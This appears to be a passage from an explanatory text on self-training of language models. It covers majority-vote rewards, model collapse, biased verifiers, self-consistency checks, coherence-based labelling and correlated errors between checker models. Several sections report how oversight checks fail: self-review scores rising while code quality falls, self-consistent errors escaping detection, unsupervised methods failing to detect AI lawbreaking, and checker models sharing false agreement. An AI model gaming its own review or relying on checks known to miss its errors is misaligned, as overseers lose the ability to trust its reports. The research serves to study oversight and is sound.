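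Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. Wilson and colleagues calculated this direction for the same answers under two rewards, one from an answer key and one from the majority vote. They compared the two directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

Two answer-key updates from different sets of problems don't agree perfectly either. Across five Qwen and Llama models, their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. The vote agreed with the answer key almost as closely, at 0.36 to 0.83. After a correction for the noise that comes from using a limited number of problems, the estimated cosine between the two rewards was between 0.997 and 1.013 on every model. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

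The votes were often wrong, but in a typical batch, a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The other problems account for the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems that had both right and wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update would still have made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

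They then corrupted the answer key in two ways. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The table shows the cosine with the uncorrupted answer key for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
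|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random flips don't change the direction of the update because they affect all kinds of answers equally. With 30% of the rewards flipped, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The difference still favors right answers but shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the model moves in the same direction by a smaller amount. The length rule adds a push towards short answers on every problem, and at 30% that push was strong enough to turn the update slightly against the answer key.

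As with a panel of judges, how much the errors matter depends on how strongly they are correlated. A hundred unrelated pushes of equal size add up to only about ten times one push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. As the batch grows, errors therefore shrink relative to the useful signal unless they share a direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the answer-key pushes of two problems was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors in the majority vote, it was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a reward made of random numbers.

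The comparison leaves out problems that the model always got right or always got wrong, because an answer key produces no update on those, although the vote often does. When Wilson and colleagues put these problems back, the part of the vote's update that pointed away from the answer-key update grew from 43% to 75% of the answer-key update's size. The corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, so this extra part looks like noise rather than a consistent error.

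### Why a match at each step is not enough

Training with the vote and training with the answer key moved in the same direction at every step but led to different results. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority of 64 answers was right on 77.2% of test problems with the vote and 84.5% with the answer key, up from 74.7% before training. Doubling the batch size didn't clearly close the gap.

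One reason may be that the vote's errors do not cancel completely over time. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine of 0.03 between them, against 0.001 for a random reward. The cosine is small, but the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. This could be the start of the shared drift in Ding's model, but the runs were too short to tell. They ended after 26 steps, less than a quarter of one pass through the training problems. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the vote also kept up with the answer key early in training.

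The sharpening theorem and the batch measurements therefore describe different situations. When training repeatedly uses the same few questions, the votes on each question strongly affect how the model answers it, and the model becomes certain of whichever answer it already preferred. In a single step on a large and varied batch, the mistakes mostly cancel and the useful patterns add up. Over a long run on many problems, even a slight tendency shared across them can grow.

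The two accounts also seem to give conflicting advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, while Ding's model implies that a larger set is more likely to collapse. The conflict is partly one of scale. Variety within a batch cancels mistakes specific to single problems, but not a preference that all the problems share. Ding's theory also assumes that training returns to the same set until every problem has settled, which doesn't happen in a short run on new problems.

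In both accounts, the coherence of the errors matters more than how common they are. A student whose notes contain scattered slips will learn some wrong dates, but one whose notes put every event a year late will also misdate events that the notes don't mention. Rahman and colleagues provide some support from full training runs in which they replaced part of an answer key with the model's most frequent wrong answer to each question. These errors came from the model itself, but each was specific to its question. Most models coped with 30% of the key being wrong, and Qwen models coped with 70% on maths and science. The error rate still matters at some point, since Llama models got worse once half the key was wrong.

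Rewards that favour one type of answer everywhere are more dangerous, even if they are usually right. Wilson and colleagues found that a separately trained reward model, two versions of a self-certainty reward and a reward for length all differed measurably in direction from the answer key. The reward model was only slightly off, with a cosine of 0.98 to the answer key, but its error had the same direction on many problems, so a larger batch would not remove it.

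A developer would need to know which kind of errors a model makes before relying on its votes. Wilson and colleagues could measure this because they had the answer key and could subtract one update from the other. Without an answer key, a developer can tell from the votes how often the model disagrees with itself, but not whether its wrong majority answers have anything in common.

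## Models trained on their own output

The methods described so far use a score or a vote to choose which answers a model learns from. A model can also train directly on unjudged text from an earlier version of itself. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality or variety that results from doing this repeatedly.

### A spread that shrinks

Suppose the adults of a town have an average height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. A simple model describes their heights with a bell curve (a normal distribution), which needs only an average and a variance. The first generation of the model estimates these two numbers from M = 100 real people, then generates 100 made-up heights. The second generation estimates the two numbers from those made-up heights alone, generates 100 more, and so on.

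The *maximum likelihood* estimate of the variance averages the squared distances of the samples from their own average. That average lies closer to the samples than the true one does, because it comes from them, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/M on average. After t rounds the expected variance is

100 × (1 − 1/M)^t.

With M = 100, this leaves 99% of the variance after one round and about 37% after 100. The expected squared error of the estimated average grows by exactly as much as the variance shrinks, so after 100 rounds the estimate is typically off by about 8 cm. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves the same relation for training sets that keep their older data.

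Statisticians routinely correct the underestimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. This keeps the average variance across many runs at 100, but most individual runs still lose variance. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. A typical corrected run therefore drops to about 36% of its starting variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with the correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the rounds continue forever.

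### Why each generation passes its own tests

The generation 60 bell curve fits the heights from generation 59 about as well as any bell curve can. Testing it on another 100 heights from generation 59 won't reveal a problem, because the variance falls by only about 1% per round, while chance alone makes the variance of 100 samples fluctuate by about 14%.

The loss of rare cases is even harder to notice. If 1% of the population has some trait, a sample of 100 people will include nobody with it 37% of the time. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies will give the trait a probability of zero. Later generations cannot produce the trait, and test sets drawn from their output will not contain it.

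Anyone who kept the original 100 heights could find the loss by comparing them with the output of generation 100. The original heights are an external check on errors introduced after the first round, but not on errors in the original sample.

### Replacing or accumulating data

Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" with a paper in *Nature*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate continuations of them, and trained the next generation on those. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every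 round, performance declined only slightly.

Apart from that 10%, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if the data accumulate instead. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, then repeatedly generated a new set of stories, either discarding or keeping the old ones. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when the old ones were discarded, but stayed as good or improved slightly when they were kept.

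Gerstgrasser and colleagues also compared the two in a linear model, where each round adds fresh noise to the data. If the first round's expected error is E, then after n rounds it is

nE with replacement, and E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation.

If E is the first model's squared error, the error after 100 rounds is 100E when each new batch replaces the earlier data and 1.63E when the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²E/6, or about 1.64E, because the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and its noise adds only E/n² to the squared error. The noise in the original data keeps its full weight in every round, so accumulation prevents most of the later error but does not correct the error in the first estimate.

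In the image experiment, a model trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

Whether such results count as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, a loss of variety and a loss of rare cases. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

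Schaeffer and colleagues object that replacement is unrealistic, since existing internet text remains available after a model is trained. They also calculate that the time until a model can produce only one output grows with the amount of data. By their estimate, people using all public text could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. That calculation covers only sampling noise. Many generators also favour likely text, which narrows the output however large the sample. If each generation of the height model produced only 90% of the variance it had fitted, ten rounds would leave 35%, even with unlimited samples. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models with replaced data deteriorated faster when they generated text more conservatively.

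Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not grow without limit under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare cases. The first prediction has held up so far. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models keep improving dramatically. This improvement is weaker evidence about the second prediction, because rare cases contribute little to an average score.

### What happens when a filter is slightly wrong

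Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it, using people, programs or other models. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out what happens when the filter has a bias of its own. They use a linear model,

y = x·θ* + noise,

where θ* is a list of unknown coefficients. A small set of real data gives the first estimate of θ*. In each round, the current estimate generates new pairs of x and y, a verifier accepts or rejects each pair, and the researchers fit a new estimate to the accepted pairs alone. The verifier accepts a pair if

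|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here θ_c is the verifier's "knowledge center", its best estimate of the coefficients. The radius r sets how far from that estimate the verifier accepts, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier outputs only yes or no, and its bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

Yi and colleagues begin with a version that has a single unknown number, which fits the example of heights. Suppose the model knows the standard deviation of 10 cm but has to estimate the average, which is really 170. A small real sample happens to give 166. The verifier accepts any height from 160 to 184, a range that includes the true average but has its centre at 172. If each round generates so many heights that sampling noise is negligible, the estimate changes as follows:

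| Round | Estimated average | Error | Share of its output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 166.0 cm | −4.0 cm | 69% |
| 1 | 169.7 cm | −0.3 cm | 76% |
| 2 | 171.1 cm | +1.1 cm | 77% |
| 3 | 171.6 cm | +1.6 cm | 77% |
| Limit | 172.0 cm | +2.0 cm | 77% |

At first the verifier rejects more short heights than tall ones, so the average of the accepted heights rises. When the estimate reaches 172, the verifier rejects equally many at both ends, and the estimate stops moving. It ends at 172 from any starting point, much as the thermostat with the biased thermometer always returns the room to 18 °C. A verifier that accepted only 167 to 177 would also bring the estimate to 172, but faster. The acceptance rate can't be used to detect the error, because it never falls as the estimate passes the true average, and a model with exactly the right average would have a slightly lower acceptance rate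 than the final one.

A verifier thus replaces the loop's random drift with its own bias. This can still improve the estimate when real data are scarce. First estimates vary from one small sample to another, and filtering pulls them all towards 172, which reduces their variance but adds bias. Yi and colleagues prove that a round of filtering helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. If the range had the same width but were centred on 170, one round with plenty of synthetic data would remove about 84% of the expected squared error.

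The verifier also needs to reject errors in both directions. Yi and colleagues prove that if the verifier has an upper limit but no lower one, the estimate drifts downwards without bound. In the example, a verifier that rejected only heights above 184 cm would keep removing the tallest people.

### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each round it produced new pictures, and a verifier kept the 10% that looked most real for each digit. The strongest verifier had been trained on 60,000 real pictures. After 40 rounds the digits were sharp, while those from a generator retrained without filtering had badly degenerated.

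The researchers scored the generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores mean closer matches. The best filtered generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer images, the generators stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve on the starting point. This suggests that the gains came from real images that the verifier had learned from and the generator had not.

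On a second measure, how well the model accounted for real test images, the model improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real pictures (lower is better here too). During this decline, it kept improving on the first measure, which is close to the verifier's standard. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to the verifier, which rewarded realistic-looking digits and rejected too many of the unusual ones.

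### Better filters and weaker ones

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies an unbiased verifier, which accepts an answer if its true error is below a fixed limit. Even with this verifier, a stricter limit does not always help. When training updated only some of the model's coefficients, tightening the limit first reduced the model's error and then increased it, partly because too few answers remained to learn from.

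Some randomness in a model's answers can be useful, because a verifier can only select answers that differ from the model's usual mistake if the model produces some. Suppose a model overestimates a quantity by 5 on average, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 5 in either direction. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 1, nearly all the accepted ones are still too high, by an average of 4.2. If the standard deviation is 10, the accepted answers are spread across the whole permitted range, and their average is only 0.4 too high.

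In practice, filters usually test something narrower than correctness. Song, Cai and Zhao (*When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, 2026) repeatedly retrained code-writing models on programs the models had written, using 5,000 per round. They compared no review, fixed checks of whether the code compiled and met simple quality rules, and review by the model itself. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model's approval scores rose while its programs solved fewer test problems. Song and colleagues also prove that self-review is equivalent to no review once a model accepts everything it writes.

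The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but every method left the models worse than when they started. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification. But a compiler, like the proof checker Lean, catches only some errors, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

### Whether stability needs an outside source

A model trained on its own output can be made to lose variety more slowly. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore tokens they already predicted with high confidence, because such tokens are especially common in machine-written text. The models could be trained on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they deteriorated. The confidence threshold is hard to set, though. In a bell-curve simulation, ignoring predictions above a threshold of 0.85 made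 the variance shrink later, but a threshold of 0.80 could make it grow without limit. A developer could tune the threshold to keep the variance the same from one round to the next, but small errors would still build up, and the developer could detect them only with real data.

Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, argues that lasting stability requires outside input. In each round of Chen's framework, the model trains on m of its own samples, mixed with a share from an "entropy reservoir" (entropy measures variety). Without the reservoir, variety falls towards a limit set by m, because m samples can contain at most m different items. A constant share from a varied reservoir keeps variety from falling below a floor, as long as training reproduces the mixture closely enough.

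Chen's reservoirs include real data, human feedback, software tools and even a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. A uniform distribution would preserve variety but add no information about the target. A height model that kept mixing in random numbers between 0 and 300 would never lose its spread, but it would describe the town badly. In one of Chen's experiments, a small language model trained on random samples of its own text kept writing varied sentences but became much worse at predicting real text. With a 10% share from the reservoir, it did well on both.

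A model trained on its own output can become more accurate only if it receives data that carry information about the target, as the data processing inequality also implies. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that if a model retrains only on synthetic data, ever larger samples can keep its error close to the first generation's but cannot reduce it below that level. Turgeman and Tirer studied a bell curve fitted to all the data accumulated so far, without labels showing which samples were real. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth only if real data keep arriving, though even a small constant share is enough in the long run. Without new real data, an archive of old data can keep the error bounded but not eliminate it.

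Models also learn from each other's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns from it, even if the second also has a good source of data. A model avoids collapse only if every model whose output reaches it, directly or through others, itself receives data from a stable source.

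Wu and colleagues count a frozen model as a stable source because its output never drifts. They assume it learned from a sample of the true distribution, so its only errors come from chance variation in that sample. A real frozen model may also pass on biases, as a frozen judge does.

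## Errors a system can find by checking itself

A closed loop can find some of its own errors. In the earlier example, if a model's answers put 61 both below and above 72, comparing them shows that one is wrong. The comparison misses the error only if the model gives the wrong answer consistently.

### Checking answers against each other

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built tests of this kind for questions whose answers nobody knows. Each test uses a rule about how the true answers must be related. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should therefore give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

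"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. On 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after the move Leela itself recommended, it put Black's chance at 0%. With eight times as much computation per position, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

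GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. For 10.9% of questions, the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. When Fluri and colleagues told it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, the share fell to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded versions of the same question differed by a large amount in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%. Improving a model on one consistency rule may therefore not make it more consistent in general.

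In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that it did better here than on forecasts because the records contained only a few facts, so it could apply simple rules. However, a judge could pass this test perfectly by following a bad rule, such as refusing everyone bail.

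People chose the rules in these experiments, but the evidence of error came entirely from the models' own answers. A language model could also write the opposite of a claim and run the comparison itself. The check can mislead when developers train a model to pass it. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its remaining errors are cases where it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A drop in contradictions can therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or only that the check catches fewer of them.

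### Asking the same question again

A second kind of self-check repeats a question and looks for answers that vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeating the question may therefore catch a smaller share of their errors.

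The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A method that looks for variation between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

A closed loop can detect some self-consistent errors, because an answer that never varies may still contradict the model's answer to another question. When Tan and colleagues asked the models whether their own answers were true, the models scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors. A small classifier that used the models' internal activity scored between 0.75 and 0.86, although it was trained on examples marked with an answer key. The models therefore contained some information about these errors that repeated sampling did not reveal.

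### Why checking can be easier than answering

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then reviews each answer, accepting 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it accepts, 64% are right, so the review raises accuracy by 24 percentage points. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this increase the *generation-verification gap*. The gap is positive whenever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If all 100 answers are wrong, the model may reject them all, but it has no right answer to select.

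*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three sources of the gap between checking an answer and producing one. Some problems, such as sudokus, take less computation to check than to solve. Facts, such as names, are often easier to recognise than to recall. In matters of taste, a reader can recognise better prose than they can write.

Eight models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores. For some older events, which people have written less about, the models could confirm the right figure but not supply it. This explains how a model can reject its own bad work without new information, since its training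 text taught it enough to recognise the answer but not enough to recall it.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. If only one answer can be right, asking about both exposes the conflict but doesn't show which answer is current.

Models do not always benefit from checking their own answers. Song and colleagues found that small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained almost nothing from reviewing their own solutions to maths problems, however they were asked to do it. Models with more pretraining generally achieved a larger share of the possible improvement. But when a model trained repeatedly on the answers it had accepted, the gain from checking shrank to zero within a handful of rounds, and the answers became less varied. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*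 (2026) also cites evidence that the value of checking depends on how hard the problem is and how able the model is.

A model that can check its answers to easy problems may be unable to check its answers to harder ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model with 4 billion parameters could train itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but without being given correct answers, it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. Smaller models often changed right solutions into wrong ones.

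Self-checks can catch mistakes that vary between attempts, conflict with other answers or fail the model's own review. They miss mistakes that recur across attempts, fit the model's other answers and pass its review.

### Internal coherence maximization

A model can also use consistency to produce training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "answer A is more helpful than answer B". It then searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score

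U = αP − I.

To calculate P, the algorithm hides each label in turn, asks how probable the model finds it given all the other labelled claims, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The search works as follows:

1. Give eight claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and let the model choose its label in light of the others.
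3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2, then train the model on the finished labels.

Accepting an occasional drop helps the search escape a poor early set of labels. The rule against contradictions exists because a model can easily predict every label if they are all "true". When Wen and colleagues removed the rule from a task comparing pairs of answers, the search nearly always ended up giving every item the same label.

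The table shows the accuracy of models trained on different labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

On the blog posts, people hired for the experiment were right only about 60% of the time. For helpfulness, the correct answer in the test was the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted a group's opinion slightly better than a model trained on individual opinions did. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the work with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings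 with separate code.

They also used ICM to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may share some of the assistant's preferences. On a benchmark with known answers, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM-trained one.

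Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible. They decided to prefer poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model or the poems indicated that the researchers preferred the sun to, say, the moon.

### What the pretrained model contributes

ICM's success with maths and misconceptions is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the pretrained model already contained information about both. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) develop a theory along these lines in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole set. ICM maximises a closely related quantity.

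In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody else uses it on either. The rest divide equally between mustard and other sauces on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and so is ketchup on fries. But only 17.5% of people choose both mustard and ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair. That pair gets fewer individual answers right on average, because each answer is right for 30% of people instead of 35%. The most coherent answers are therefore not always the most accurate ones, even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate.

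According to the theory, coherence acts as a *regulariser*, a penalty that stops a learner from adopting a complicated explanation to fit a few examples. The penalty is the number of bits needed to write down a set of answers, using the model's probabilities to make likely sets short. Suppose the correct answers take B bits, and a learner picks the set of answers that does best on N labelled examples after subtracting the penalty. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

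accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4B + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ))/N].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits to encode, but only 37% if they take 1,000. The method therefore works best with a model that already assigns the correct answers high probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that a related worst-case guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generated the data. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available. They write that the supervised signal is "already embedded in the pretrained prior".

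These guarantees apply to a learner that also has labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that maximising coherence alone achieves much the same. They also point out that a good worst-case guarantee does not make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared theirs with other regularisers.

One objection is that the most coherent set of answers could be a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most such sets improbable, because they conflict with so much of the training text. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. It probably isn't enough where the training text repeats a mistake more often than it corrects it, since the model would then treat the mistake as more probable than the truth.

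In a small experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires an answer key.

### Three stress tests

Standard benchmarks may make these methods look more reliable than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) points out that benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of true and false claims, that every claim has a definite answer, and that no other feature is more prominent than truth. The paper introduces datasets without these advantages and uses them to test several methods on Llama 3.1 models.

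Bootstrapped prompting repeatedly labels examples using the model's previous labels. It stood in for ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which a claim and its denial get opposite scores. CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that agreed better with the answer key. That choice supplies the missing bit of information about whether to reverse all the answers. They also tested *easy-to-hard* training, which uses correct labels only for a much simpler task, such as comparing two numbers.

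The first stress test added a distracting feature to pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer as one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. If a model always labels the professor's answer as correct, its labels are consistent with each other, so a consistency check gives no reason to reject them.

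The same thing happened with a collection of political statements. When the prompt asked which were factually correct, nearly every method produced coherent labels, but they matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a similar test on news comments, most methods also produced coherent labels, but these matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

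The second test used unbalanced training data. The methods had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, as real ones usually would be. Easy-to-hard training reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but no other method got above 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, easy-to-hard training reached 0.67. Imbalance did not always reduce performance. On maths solutions, CCS did worse when all the training examples were correct, as expected, but about as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect.

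For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean the method scored both kinds alike and near 100% would be ideal. The figure was below 60% for every method, including some that separated right from wrong maths solutions well, so a confident score did not show that a question had a correct answer.

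Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined many internal directions, in the hope that some would track truth. The other added easy labelled examples to the unsupervised method. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three tests. On the political statements, combining directions was the only approach that tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning.

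Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that retrains the whole model, as ICM does in its final step, so ICM might do better. They also admit that mixing school maths with political opinions is artificial. They could see the failures because their tests had an answer key. A developer who used such a method to detect AI lawbreaking that people could not recognise would have no key, and might not learn that the method had failed until the failure caused serious harm.

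## Using other models as checkers

A developer without an answer key can use a second model to check the first. The second model is an external check only on mistakes it does not share with the first, whether or not the same company made both models.

### When both models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues use the term *false agreement* for cases in which two models accept the same false claim. Suppose the first model accepts a share p₁ of all false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ. The share that both accept is then

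FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose a model accepts 5% of false claims and its checker accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the checker exposes nine in ten of the model's mistakes. If the checker repeats every mistake the model makes, both accept 5%, and the checker exposes none. The checker's own error rate is 10% in both cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, so the checker misses half of the model's mistakes.

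A checker that differs more from the model is not always better. If its errors were independent of the model's but it accepted half of all false claims, the rate of false agreement would again be 2.5%.

### A floor that needs no answer key

Calculating p₁, p₂ or ρ requires knowing which claims are false. But Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum for false agreement from the models' verdicts alone. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and count the pairs in which both models accept both claims. Both models have then accepted a false claim, whichever of the two it is. The share of pairs where this happens is the *consistency floor*.

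Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a false one, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. False agreement is then 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. The floor excludes the other four pairs because at least one model rejects the true claim in each.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone cannot give a higher minimum, because two models that make the same consistent error look just like two models that are both right.

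Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Many of these models say "yes" too readily, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for counting an answer as acceptance. On three datasets of reading questions and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models agreed on were false. The floor was only 2% to 11%, so most of the shared error produced no joint contradiction. On a fourth dataset, of simple facts, less than 3% of the agreed claims were false.

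The floor is valid only if the two claims in each pair contradict each other. If both are true, models that accept both have made no mistake, and the floor comes out too high. The benchmarks in this experiment supplied the opposing claims, but in ordinary use a person or a model would have to write them.

Choosing a checker from another model family is a common precaution, but it helped very little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, and the rest came from each model's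 own error rate. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing who made the models. The models judged fixed claims from benchmarks, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that the other wrote.

### How many judges a panel is worth

The *effective number of judges* is how many independent judges would give as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, it is

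k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula restates Arbuzov's result for a panel of evaluators, so the effective number stays below 1/φ however many judges join.

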